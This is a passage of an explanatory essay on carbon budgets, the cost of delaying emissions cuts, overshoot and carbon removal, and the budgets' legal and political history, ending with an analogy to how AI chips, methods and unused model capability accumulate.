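Delay affects sea level and ocean acidity as well as peak temperature, but those two are harder to calculate because they require a model with a three-dimensional ocean. Pfister and Stocker studied all three with a model simple enough to run 3,510 times. They varied the rates at which emissions grew and then fell, the climate sensitivity, and the year cuts began, from 2015 to 2045. For each combination of rates, they plotted the outcome against the starting year and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the cost of delay.

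With emissions growing by 2% a year and a mid-range climate sensitivity, each decade of delay added 0.3 to 0.7 °C to peak warming. The increase was larger when the later cuts were slower. Across all three sensitivities, the peak was rising 3 to 7.5 times as fast as temperatures had risen between 1951 and 2012. A government that judged by observed warming would therefore have badly underestimated how much its delay was adding to the peak.

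That multiple no longer applies. Much of it came from growth in emissions, because each year of delay meant starting the cuts from a higher level. With flat emissions, each decade of delay raises the eventual peak by about 0.19 °C, which is also how much carbon dioxide now warms the planet in a decade. Human-caused warming from all sources is faster, at 0.27 °C a decade, partly because the air is getting cleaner. The measured rate of warming is now a reasonable guide to how fast delay raises the peak, though the peak itself is still well above today's temperature.

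Sea level responds much more slowly. Water expands as it warms, and Pfister and Stocker found that a decade of delay added only about 2 cm of this expansion by 2100. By the year 3000 it added 8 to 21 cm, because heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean. Melting ice raises sea level further. Their model had no ice sheets, so they used published ratios to roughly estimate a total rise of 0.43 to 1.16 metres per decade of delay. These figures also assume 2% growth, so a decade of delay would add less today.

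The result for corals is the most alarming. Reefs need seawater rich in aragonite, the mineral corals use to build their skeletons, and carbon dioxide makes that water scarcer. If cuts had started in 2015, about 10–75% of the pre-industrial area of suitable water would have remained in 2100, depending on how fast emissions fell. Each decade of delay removed roughly 25–80% of the area that could still have been saved. More than a decade has passed since 2015. Emissions have grown more slowly than in the scenarios, so the loss is probably towards the lower end of that range, but the model leaves out the heat stress that is already killing corals.

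### When waiting costs nothing

A tonne emitted in 2026 does no more harm to the climate than a tonne emitted in 2040. A carbon budget limits total emissions, regardless of when they occur. Cutting emissions by 4% a year from the start of 2026 uses 1,050 billion tonnes, and so does holding them flat for five years and then cutting by 5% a year. Both paths lead to about the same peak temperature. Delay does harm through the extra emissions it allows, and faster cuts later can make up for them.

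Sanderson and colleagues have evidence that warming depends very little on when a given total of carbon is emitted. About 90 years after emissions stopped, average warming in their constant-emission runs differed by only 0.05 °C from that in the older runs, which had the same total emissions but mostly towards the end.

Some kinds of damage depend on when emissions occur as well as on their total. The acidity of surface seawater in 2100 depends on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air around that time, so two emissions paths with the same total can produce different acidity. Sea level depends on how long the ocean has been warm, so early emissions are slightly worse than late ones. For peak temperature, though, the argument about delay is entirely about whether later cuts will be faster.

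The delay sensitivity assumes that nobody uses the delay to make later cuts easier. If technology gets cheaper in the meantime, a government may be able to cut faster later, and the formula shows how much faster it would have to cut. Suppose it can cut emissions by 4% a year now, or spend a year preparing first. It breaks even on peak warming if the preparation lets it cut by 4.2% a year, which seems a modest improvement. Five years of preparation would have to raise the rate to 5%. Waiting to prepare made much more sense when the budget was large, because under the 1.5 °C budget a single year of preparation would have to raise the rate from 32% to 48%, and no research programme is going to do that.

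Delay can also make later cuts slower. A coal plant built during the wait may run for forty years, and its owners will resist closing it early. If one year of such building lowered the achievable rate of cuts from 4% to 3.5%, future emissions would rise by 150 billion tonnes, more than three times that year's own emissions. Pfister and Stocker mention both effects and accept that the start and speed of the cuts can't be chosen independently. They also cite economic studies in which postponing cuts makes a given target more expensive and eventually impossible. Economists were already arguing in the 1990s over which effect is stronger.

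Experience since then supports deploying clean technology over waiting. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in global energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project. They probably could not have reached that share through laboratory research alone, without mass production. A delay spent deploying clean technology is an early start on cutting emissions, so it does little to support the case for waiting.

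### Cooling the planet again

If the world exceeds a temperature limit, it could still try to bring warming back below it. Reisinger (2025) defines overshoot as going past a given level of warming and then declining back below it, but people often use the word for the first part only. Rogelj (2026) recommends keeping to the word's ordinary meaning and saying "exceedance" or "peak warming" when that is what is meant. The distinction matters because calling the coming breach of 1.5 °C an overshoot assumes that warming will fall back below that level, which is not guaranteed.

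Cutting emissions to zero would stop the warming but not reverse it. *Overshoot*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, explains that temperatures fall only if people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit and keep doing so. If removal cools the planet as effectively as emissions warm it, lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would require a net removal of about 220 billion tonnes. Getting back to 1.5 °C would take 440 billion tonnes from 1.7 °C and 670 billion from 1.8 °C.

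The third flat10MIP run tested whether removing carbon cools the climate as much as emitting it warms it. After 100 years at a constant 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, the modellers lowered emissions in a straight line, through zero in year 150 and down to minus 10 billion tonnes a year in year 200. They kept emissions at that level until year 300, by which time total removals equalled total emissions. Because the emissions path is smooth and symmetrical, any asymmetry in the temperature comes from the climate itself.

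Sanderson and colleagues checked for lopsidedness in four ways. They compared the temperature at net zero with what the straight-line rule predicts. They compared the temperatures in years 100 and 200, when the running total was 1,000 billion tonnes, first rising and then falling. They measured how much warming or cooling remained when the total returned to zero. They also counted the years between net zero and peak warming. If temperature followed the running total perfectly, all four results would be zero.

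The temperature peaked before net zero in most models and afterwards in some. On the way down, the models spread out by roughly 10% of the TCRE in either direction, with no general tendency to be too warm or too cold. The zero emissions commitment explained most of the difference between the way up and the way down. The spread was wider at the end, with individual models finishing anywhere from 0.7 °C colder to 0.5 °C warmer than before the first emissions.

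Temperature can return to its old level without the rest of the climate system doing so. When cumulative emissions had returned to zero, the oceans held 120 to 220 billion tonnes more carbon than at the start, while the land had gained none or lost some. The air must therefore have held less carbon dioxide than before the industrial era. Some models were still warmer than at the start, which fits with heat coming back out of the deep ocean.

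Removing a tonne of CO2 seems to lower global temperature almost as much as emitting a tonne raises it, at least on average. Forster and colleagues say this symmetry is likely to hold for small excesses over the budget and holds less well for large ones. The excess from one year of delay is well within the range where removal should work.

But simple climate models, which analysts use for most work on overshoot because they need little computing power, tended to overestimate the cooling from carbon removal. Two of the three simple models in the comparison showed more cooling than any of the full Earth system models.

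### How much carbon dioxide can people remove?

The modellers simulated removing the equivalent of 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for a century. Novel methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, actually remove about 2 million tonnes a year. That offsets less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. At this rate, it would take some 19,000 years to remove 2025's fossil emissions.

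Forests remove far more, but new and regrown forests still offset only around half of the 3.8 billion tonnes that permanent deforestation emits each year. Forests are also a less secure store than rock, because they can burn. Climate change may weaken some removal methods, as Rathke (2026) points out in *CO₂-Entnahme im Overshoot*, so removal could become less effective just when it is most needed.

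*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) starts from an emission path that looks safe because its central estimate of peak warming is close to 1.5 °C. The path reaches net zero around the middle of the century and, on that estimate, requires no net carbon removal. The paper runs this path through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with a physically plausible response, and calculates how much removal each version would need to be at 1.5 °C in 2100.

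Many versions needed none, but the middle half of the results ran from zero to 400 billion tonnes, and a quarter needed more. Most of this came from the chance that the planet warms more per tonne than expected. Warming that continues after net zero could by itself require up to 200 billion tonnes. Schleussner and colleagues conclude that the world should build the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as insurance, even if it plans never to exceed 1.5 °C.

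They also doubt that it can, because novel removal would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050 and faces weak policy support, untested technology, public opposition and competition for land. So the paper recommends cutting emissions as fast as possible and keeping removal in reserve in case warming is worse than expected. Removal already committed to offsetting ordinary emissions would not be available for that. Their model was the only simple one whose cooling roughly matched that of the full models in flat10MIP, which makes the result more credible, but the model may still miss sudden losses of carbon from permafrost, peat and forests.

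The world is no longer on the path that earlier scenarios started from. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that in updated scenarios, warming peaks at around 1.7 °C at best, with a 50% chance of staying below that level. Returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 depends on substantial carbon dioxide removal in the second half of the century. The most ambitious scenarios in State of CDR, an assessment of carbon dioxide removal, assume a complete phase-out of fossil fuels and an end to deforestation, but still require net removal to return to 1.5 °C.

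Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* describes a United Nations report that puts the practical limit for returning to 1.5 °C this century at a peak of 1.8 °C. Above that peak, a return "becomes increasingly challenging." UNEP's best case is now a peak of 1.8 °C, which is already at the limit. The article adds that only 12 projects have succeeded in taking carbon from the air and storing it underground, and that scientists aren't sure there is enough suitable rock.

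Weber (2026), introducing a paper called *Anchoring overshoot in reality*, is even more pessimistic and expects a return to 1.5 °C, if it happens at all, to take centuries. Illustrations of overshoot often show the temperature falling about as fast as it rose, but cooling that fast would require a carbon removal industry about the size of today's fossil fuel industry.

The arithmetic supports the longer timescale. Coming down from 1.8 °C would take 67 years at a net removal of 10 billion tonnes a year, which is roughly five thousand times what novel methods remove now. At 2 billion tonnes a year, it would take more than 300 years. A return by 2100 is physically possible, but an industry that barely exists would have to become one of the largest in the world within a few decades, and then keep operating with a cooler planet as its only product.

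### What a return would not restore

Even if the removal works and the global average returns to 1.5 °C, regional climates may still differ from those of a world that never went higher. Schleussner and colleagues compared overshoot with stabilization in two Earth system models and found that the difference lasted for centuries. Much of it came from the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which weaken as the planet warms and recover late. In one model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time and then warmed again. Tropical rain belts shifted in both models.

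Sea level is harder to reverse. It behaves like a second stock, filled by heat, and keeps rising until the ocean and ice have caught up with the temperature. Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries*, found that sea level rise and permafrost thaw would intensify for centuries even if warming stabilized at 1.5 to 2 °C. Stabilizing these impacts at the lowest attainable level would require net removal to continue well beyond the 23rd century, so a removal programme that stopped once the temperature was back at 1.5 °C would stop much too early to achieve this.

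Other losses cannot be reversed on any human timescale. A species that dies out during the warm decades stays extinct, even if its habitat later recovers. An ice sheet can in principle regrow from snowfall, but this takes many thousands of years.

Pfister and Stocker quote an estimate that each degree of warming raises sea level by 2.3 metres over 2,000 years. On that basis, the 0.019 °C from one more year of flat emissions adds about 4 cm. Removing the same 42 billion tonnes later would prevent only the rise that had not yet happened, and the longer the removal takes, the less of the rise is left to prevent.

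## How did carbon budgets change the argument about when to act?

Governments used to set climate targets for emissions in a chosen year, or for the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Under a carbon budget, every tonne people emit now leaves less for later, so the budget shows the effect of a year's delay in a way the earlier targets did not. Campaigners used this to argue against new coal mines and oil fields, and German judges used it to show that slow cuts today would restrict people's freedom after 2030. Global emissions have kept rising despite these arguments.

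### Why the idea took twenty years to catch on

In 1989 Florentin Krause, Wilfrid Bach and Jonathan Koomey proposed that governments choose a warming limit, calculate the total emissions it allows, and then set targets for particular years that fit that total. Lahn (2018), in *The history and politics of the carbon budget*, notes that the European Union in effect adopted the warming limit and the targets for particular years but skipped the total.

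Krause and his co-authors had called the total an approximation, because scientists then believed that warming depended on when people emitted the carbon dioxide. Choosing when to cut emissions seemed like a question for economists, who looked for the cheapest way to do it. In 1992, governments signed a UN climate convention that aimed to stabilize the concentration of greenhouse gases. For years afterwards, the IPCC's reports compared emission paths that would lead to 450 or 550 parts per million.

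Stabilizing the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere lets low emissions continue, as long as the oceans and land absorb them. The argument was therefore about the best rate of emissions, and a government could defend waiting by arguing that later cuts would be cheaper. Under a carbon budget, net emissions have to stop once the budget runs out.

Ken Caldeira and James Kasting found in 1993 that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same amount of warming regardless of when people emit it. Scientists made little use of this finding for policy until 2008 and 2009. One of the scientists who developed the carbon budget at that time told Lahn that the point had seemed so obvious that they weren't sure it was worth a paper.

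Policymakers already had budgets of a sort. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for example, capped each industrial country's average emissions over five years. The new research made a budget look like a physical limit instead of an accounting rule. *Changing climate change* (Lahn 2020) quotes an IPCC scientist who said the budget needed "no assumptions on scenarios, no economics, no optimization, nothing." That was too strong, because the budget's size also depends on future emissions of methane and other gases, which researchers estimate using economic scenarios.

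### How the budget got into an IPCC report

When the scientists presented their 2009 papers to climate negotiators, the negotiators said the findings would first have to go through the IPCC. No government had asked the IPCC for a carbon budget. According to Lahn, the idea came from scientists writing the chapter on long-term climate change, some of whom had worked on the 2009 research. Climate modelling had changed little since the previous report, and they wanted to offer policymakers something new.

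Government delegates met in September 2013 to approve the report's summary line by line. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on cumulative emissions, and critics complained that its main graph ignored other greenhouse gases. The authors had expected objections and had supported every sentence of the chapter with references. Colleagues elsewhere calculated new figures during the meeting whenever delegates asked. The objectors gave way in the early hours of the final day, and delegates approved the passage last.

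Another IPCC report in 2014 added a table of budgets for different temperature limits. Some developing countries wanted the table to include 1.5 °C, but hardly anyone had studied that limit. The scientists therefore took the numbers from model runs meant for higher temperatures, which caused trouble three years later.

The most important consequence of a carbon budget is that emissions must eventually reach net zero. Experts had explained this to governments before the 2015 Paris conference, and the Paris Agreement set the aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. British law reflects the change. In 2008 Parliament required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and in 2019 it raised this to 100%. After an 80% cut, if the remaining fifth were carbon dioxide, it would keep adding to warming for as long as it continued.

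### Late cuts, unburnable fuel and later generations

A country that cuts emissions early and one that cuts them late can both meet a target for a single year, as the earlier example of two countries showed. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative carbon emissions targets for climate policy*, an account of the influence of Myles Allen's research, therefore describes the focus on emission rates in 2020 and 2050 as "misplaced." Millar, Allen and colleagues observed in *The cumulative carbon budget and its implications* in 2016 that the overwhelming majority of climate policies still dealt with the yearly flow of emissions in 2030 or 2050, although climate change was a stock problem.

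A fixed total can also be compared with the coal, oil and gas still in the ground. Bill Hare made that comparison for Greenpeace in 1997, and again as a co-author of one of the 2009 papers. In the IPCC's 2014 table, the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C was about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Known fossil fuel reserves held at least 3,670 billion, so at most 27% of them could be burned within the budget unless companies captured the carbon dioxide. Delegates accepted the comparison without dispute, and some of the scientists wondered whether Saudi Arabia's delegates had noticed it.

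Carbon Tracker, a British think tank, warned investors that much of this fuel was "unburnable" and that money spent on finding more of it might be lost. The writer Bill McKibben presented the same arithmetic to a mass audience in 2012. He had named his campaign group, 350.org, after a target concentration of 350 parts per million, but he now campaigned on the budget. Lahn links much of the later activism against fossil fuel projects to the idea of a carbon budget.

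A carbon budget limits emissions, not mining or drilling, so it does not by itself require leaving the fuel in the ground. Shell told Oxford that the same research had helped it build internal support for carbon capture, including a $1.35 billion project in Canada. The budget also does not settle whose reserves should stay unused. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, points out that closing the least efficient producers first could hurt poor countries that want to use their own reserves for development.

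A budget also lets us calculate how much work one generation leaves to the next. Suppose a country emits 10 units a year and has a budget of 100. If it halves its emissions in a straight line over ten years, it uses 75 units, and the remaining 25 allow ten more years to reach zero. If it cuts only from 10 to 8 over the same ten years, it uses 90 units, which leaves two and a half years to get from 8 to zero.

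### Five-year budgets in Britain

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 caps total greenhouse gas emissions over successive five-year periods, and Parliament sets each cap about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, which the Act created, advises on reducing emissions and reports on progress every year. Emissions from all five years count toward the cap, so a government can't meet it by cutting emissions only in the final year. It can borrow up to 1% of the next period's budget.

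These budgets cover all the main greenhouse gases. The committee derives them from a path to net zero that it considers feasible, not by dividing up the global carbon budget. They share the global budget's main advantage of counting emissions on the way to net zero.

Courts can also test a government's plans against a carbon budget much more easily than against a general promise to cut emissions. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net-zero strategy unlawful. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts the sixth budget required, but ministers had not explained the shortfall to Parliament. The government wrote a new plan, and in May 2024 the court ruled that one unlawful too.

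The system depends on later parliaments keeping it. The budget for 2038 to 2042 would commit the UK to an 87% cut in emissions by 2040 (Holder, 2026, *Seventh Carbon Budget*). MPs approved it in June by a comfortable majority, but the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *A decisive moment*). The Act itself had passed almost without opposition in 2008, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

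### What judges in Germany and Strasbourg made of it

Germany's Constitutional Court used a carbon budget to decide whether a climate law was fair to younger people. The law required emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but had no adequate plan for the years after. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share to keep warming to 1.75 °C. In March 2021 the judges found that the emissions the law permitted would largely use up this budget by 2030.

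Nearly everything people do still causes some emissions, so the judges reasoned that very steep cuts after 2030 would severely restrict people's freedom. They ruled that the law violated fundamental rights because it left those cuts so poorly defined. The estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes was good enough to show that the law put off too much of the emissions cuts, but too uncertain for them to find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change itself.

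Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. This is the clearest case of a carbon budget changing a national decision, though in 2024 parliament loosened the law by dropping binding yearly limits for individual sectors.

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights went further in one respect. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, had brought a case against Switzerland over the danger from heatwaves. Switzerland argued that there was no established method for working out a national carbon budget, but the judges replied that it still had to quantify its emission limits, with a budget or an equivalent. They cited an estimate that, with equal shares per person, Switzerland could emit 440 million tonnes from 2020 for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Even with its planned cuts, it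 would use that up by about 2034.

The judges found a violation of the right to private and family life, partly because Switzerland had no carbon budget. The ruling has achieved less than the German one. The Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough, and the European governments that supervise the court's judgments kept the case open in 2025.

In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice started from the 1.5 °C limit rather than a carbon budget, and held that countries' climate plans, taken together, must be capable of meeting that limit. It also noted that scientists can calculate each country's contribution to total emissions, past and present. Those calculations may help countries seeking compensation, but they don't establish how much any country may still emit. To set that amount, the judges would have needed a rule for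 dividing up the carbon budget, and governments have never agreed on one.

### Who gets what is left

In 2009 advisers to the German government proposed giving every country a share of a global carbon budget. Experts close to the Chinese government proposed a version that also counted past emissions. Campaigners used that version to argue that rich countries had already exceeded their share and owed compensation.

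The choice of rule matters more than most of the scientific uncertainty. Take the 500 billion tonnes that remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7 °C. The United States produces 13% of fossil emissions and has about 4% of the world's people, while India produces 8% and has about 18%. Ignoring emissions from land use, two simple rules give:

| Rule | United States | India |
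|---|---|---|
| Share of current emissions | 65 billion tonnes (13 years) | 40 billion tonnes (13 years) |
| Share of population | 20 billion tonnes (4 years) | 90 billion tonnes (29 years) |

The years show how long each share would last at the country's current rate of emissions. Dividing the budget by current emissions rewards countries for having polluted more. Dividing it by population would require the United States to reach zero emissions almost at once or buy a huge number of allowances. "Countries aren't going to be willing to share out a pie," the climate researcher Glen Peters says in Scientific American's *How the “Carbon Budget” Is Causing Problems*.

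Peters and Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, would rather have countries set dates for reaching net zero. Such dates are easier to agree on because no country has to accept a share of a global budget. But a net-zero date is a target for a single year, so it has the weakness that budgets were supposed to fix. The British system is a reasonable compromise because it sets both a date and limits on emissions before then.

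### The clock that went backwards

In September 2017 Richard Millar, Myles Allen and colleagues put the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at about 700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some earlier studies had put it at 200 to 400 billion. They took the warming so far to be 0.9 °C and estimated how much carbon dioxide would cause another 0.6 °C. Critics replied that other temperature records showed more warming, and that the new estimate assumed deep cuts in other greenhouse gases. A tenth of a degree corresponds to about 222 billion tonnes, so the choice of temperature record alone could account for around half of the increase.

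The Daily Mail ran the headline "Fear of global warming is exaggerated, say scientists." Geden worried instead that the larger budget let experts reuse an old message. For decades they had told governments that time had almost run out but that acting now could still succeed, and emissions had kept rising. He argued that budgets had influenced what governments said about the climate but not what they decided. He wanted scientists to say that 1.5 °C was not plausible unless governments took certain steps, rather than that it was feasible if they did.

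The research institute Climate Analytics (2018) replied that any notion of "more time" was "completely ill advised," because emissions had to halve by 2030 in any case. This was sound advice, but it didn't answer Geden's point about how governments use uncertainty.

The budget has held up better since then than he might have expected. RealClimate's *Everyone is talking about emissions budgets* cites a budget of 420 billion tonnes from the start of 2018 for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. People emitted about 330 billion tonnes over the next eight years, which would leave 90 billion. Forster and colleagues estimate 80 billion for the start of 2026. A government that had simply subtracted each year's emissions from the 2018 figure would have been about right, though partly by luck, because scientists revised the figure both up and down in the meantime.

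Geden's complaint about decisions was fair when he made it, but the German ruling three years later went beyond talk because it changed the law.

### Twelve years to save the planet

Dividing a carbon budget by yearly emissions gives the number of years until it runs out, and people soon treated that number as a deadline. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. News reports and activists took the earliest date to mean that there were "12 years" left to prevent catastrophe.

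Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, warned that people would stop believing climate scientists when the deadline passed without a sudden disaster. They also feared that talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian government or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Geoengineering could hold the temperature below the limit while carbon dioxide kept accumulating, so governments would only be postponing the problem.

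The twelve-year forecast now looks good, since human-caused warming is on course to reach 1.5 °C around 2030. But it was a mistake to treat that date as a threshold. Budget science doesn't support this, because global temperature rises by about the same amount for each tonne of CO2 emitted before or after warming reaches 1.5 °C. Some kinds of damage may have thresholds, but nobody can use a carbon budget to work out when they will be crossed.

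Asayama objects more broadly that a sense of scarcity makes people concentrate on what they lack and neglect everything else, so climate politics shrinks to managing a number and leaves out questions of fairness. He accepts that the twelve-year deadline may have made people pay more attention. But his evidence for the harmful effect comes from general research on people short of money or time, and it may not apply to whole societies. The German case is also evidence against his view, because the budget there brought a question of fairness into court.

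The word "budget" caused unease from the start. Caldeira disliked describing any emissions as "allowable," and warned that policymakers would "let the guys down the road deal with it." Asayama et al. (2021) add that governments overspend their financial budgets all the time, so a carbon deficit could come to seem normal too. RealClimate defends the budget on the grounds that all policy has to start from the best advice available and adjust later. If warming is largely irreversible, uncertainty about the budget is a reason to cut emissions faster. That is a good answer to doubts about the exact number, but a weaker one to Caldeira, who was worried about what governments would do once they had spent the budget.

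### What happened to emissions

Fossil emissions were about 33 billion tonnes in 2010, the year after the budget papers, and will be 38.2 billion in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Total emissions, including those from land use, are at a record high. CSIRO describes the budget for 1.5 °C as "virtually exhausted."

Forty economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. But they produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, and cheaper solar and wind power probably did more to reduce theirs than any argument about budgets. It is impossible to say how much the idea of carbon budgets reduced emissions, because there is no comparable world without it. The idea clearly changed laws and court cases more than it changed global emissions.

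Scientists and officials have become blunter about the 1.5 °C limit. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the annual count of global emissions, said in 2025 that staying below it was "no longer plausible," as New Atlas reported, almost exactly the wording Geden had asked for seven years earlier. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in 2019 of "irreversible climate disruption" beyond 1.5 °C. By October 2025 he said the world would inevitably exceed the limit, but insisted that temperatures could come back down by the end of the century.

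Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that governments might extend the deadline in this way. If the 1.5 °C limit only has to be met in 2100, a government can exceed the budget now and still say it supports the limit. Someone else then has to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, most of it after 2050. The German judges had objected to a much smaller shift of the burden, from the 2020s to the 2030s.

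## What accumulates in AI, and does it last?

Carbon dioxide lasts, does more harm the more of it there is, and is slow and expensive to remove. Chips, better methods, unused ability in existing models, and people's dependence on AI all build up from year to year, but none has all three properties. Better methods come closest because nobody can unlearn them, but they do no harm until somebody runs them on chips, and chips wear out. Safety research and software fixes also build up, so the risk can sometimes fall over time.

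### Chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures the total computing power of the world's AI chips in units of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take three to six months to install, so only 12 to 16 million of these were running.

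The total tripled in 2025. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6 times, which would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of December. These figures are rough. For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

Almost all of this computing power is new. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. The true share is a little higher, because the list leaves out some makers in those years. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

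People disagree about how long AI chips last. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts their useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect who blames heat and electrical stress. The blogger Sean Goedecke collects evidence that they last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old chips in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020.

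Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that even a chip that still works is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. Most older chips are probably well short of that point today. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% this year, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand seems to be growing much faster than supply. Chips do leave the most demanding work early, however. Epoch AI found that the median time from a chip's release to its last use in training one of the ten largest models is 3.9 years.

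The bathtub equation shows when this disagreement matters. The table below assumes that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and that a fixed share of chips retires each year. The growth rate is the one that *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found for the period since 2024.

| Average life of a chip | Total today, compared with chips that never wear out | Left 3 years after sales stop | Left after 10 years |
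|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65% | 22% | under 1% |
| 4 years | 79% | 47% | 8% |
| 8 years | 88% | 69% | 29% |

While sales grow this fast, the chips' lifetime has little effect on the total. Even a two-year lifetime makes the total only a third smaller, and growth makes up that difference in about six months. If sales stopped, the lifetime would determine how quickly the total shrank. At first it would probably shrink more slowly than the table suggests, because most of the chips are new.

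Chip sales would also take time to stop. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so chips would keep arriving for projects already under way unless somebody cancelled them. Some of the investment will outlast the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on land, buildings and power supply.

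Chips differ most from carbon dioxide in how they cause harm. Carbon dioxide in the air traps heat whatever people do, while the harm from chips depends on what people run on them. A chip does nothing without power, and the number of chips only limits how much AI can run at once. Much of what people run has little to do with the most advanced models. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents used by five leading developers at the end of 2025, between 38% and 51% of the total running. Other chips do jobs such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram.

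Chips are also physically much easier to get rid of than carbon dioxide. Each one draws around 1,000 watts, and cutting off the electricity stops it at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so one government could reach most of it. The owners would fight a shutdown, and they could switch idle chips back on later, which is why hardware overhang comes up in arguments about pausing AI.

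### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency, or how much ability a given amount of computation produces, lasts much longer than any chip. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and no government could recall it now. In the bathtub equation, τ for a published method is close to infinite. Companies keep some of their methods secret, and a few might be lost if a company closed, but rivals often discover the same methods independently.

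If better AI methods cause harm, they do so through the chips that run them. A method that halves the computation needed for a task has the same effect on that task as doubling the number of chips, and it works on old chips as well as new ones. Nothing similar happens with carbon dioxide, where the equivalent would be a discovery in 2026 that made every tonne emitted since 1850 warm the planet twice as much.

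It is hard to say how fast methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation language models needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a given amount of computation achieves what 2.8 times as much would have achieved a year earlier, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

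*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) disputes what this rate means. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, added published results for others, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation. Someone training a small model has therefore gained far less from better methods than the rate suggests. Some of the gain also appeared only because companies kept training larger models.

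Progress looks much faster when measured by prices. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain little of this, since chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year. But prices also depend on competition and profit margins, and a hundredfold range is of little use for choosing a single number. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year is a reasonable middle figure for how methods improved up to 2023, though it leaves out most of what companies have since learned about training models to reason.

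Methods would probably improve more slowly if chips stopped accumulating. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Epoch AI expects slower growth in computing power to lead to fewer experiments and discoveries. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025.

### Ability nobody has drawn out yet

A trained model can often do more than its makers know. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%, without changing the model, by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions. Ability that a model already has but nobody yet uses is called capability overhang.

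In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can be improved after its original training. They looked at better prompts, access to tools such as web browsers, programs that let a model work through a task in stages, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and further training on better data. For each technique, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

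The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so gains of 5 to 20 times equal one to two years of that growth. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, AI would probably keep getting more capable for some time as people found better ways to use existing ones. The climate equivalent would be a zero emissions commitment (the further change in temperature after emissions stop) well above zero.

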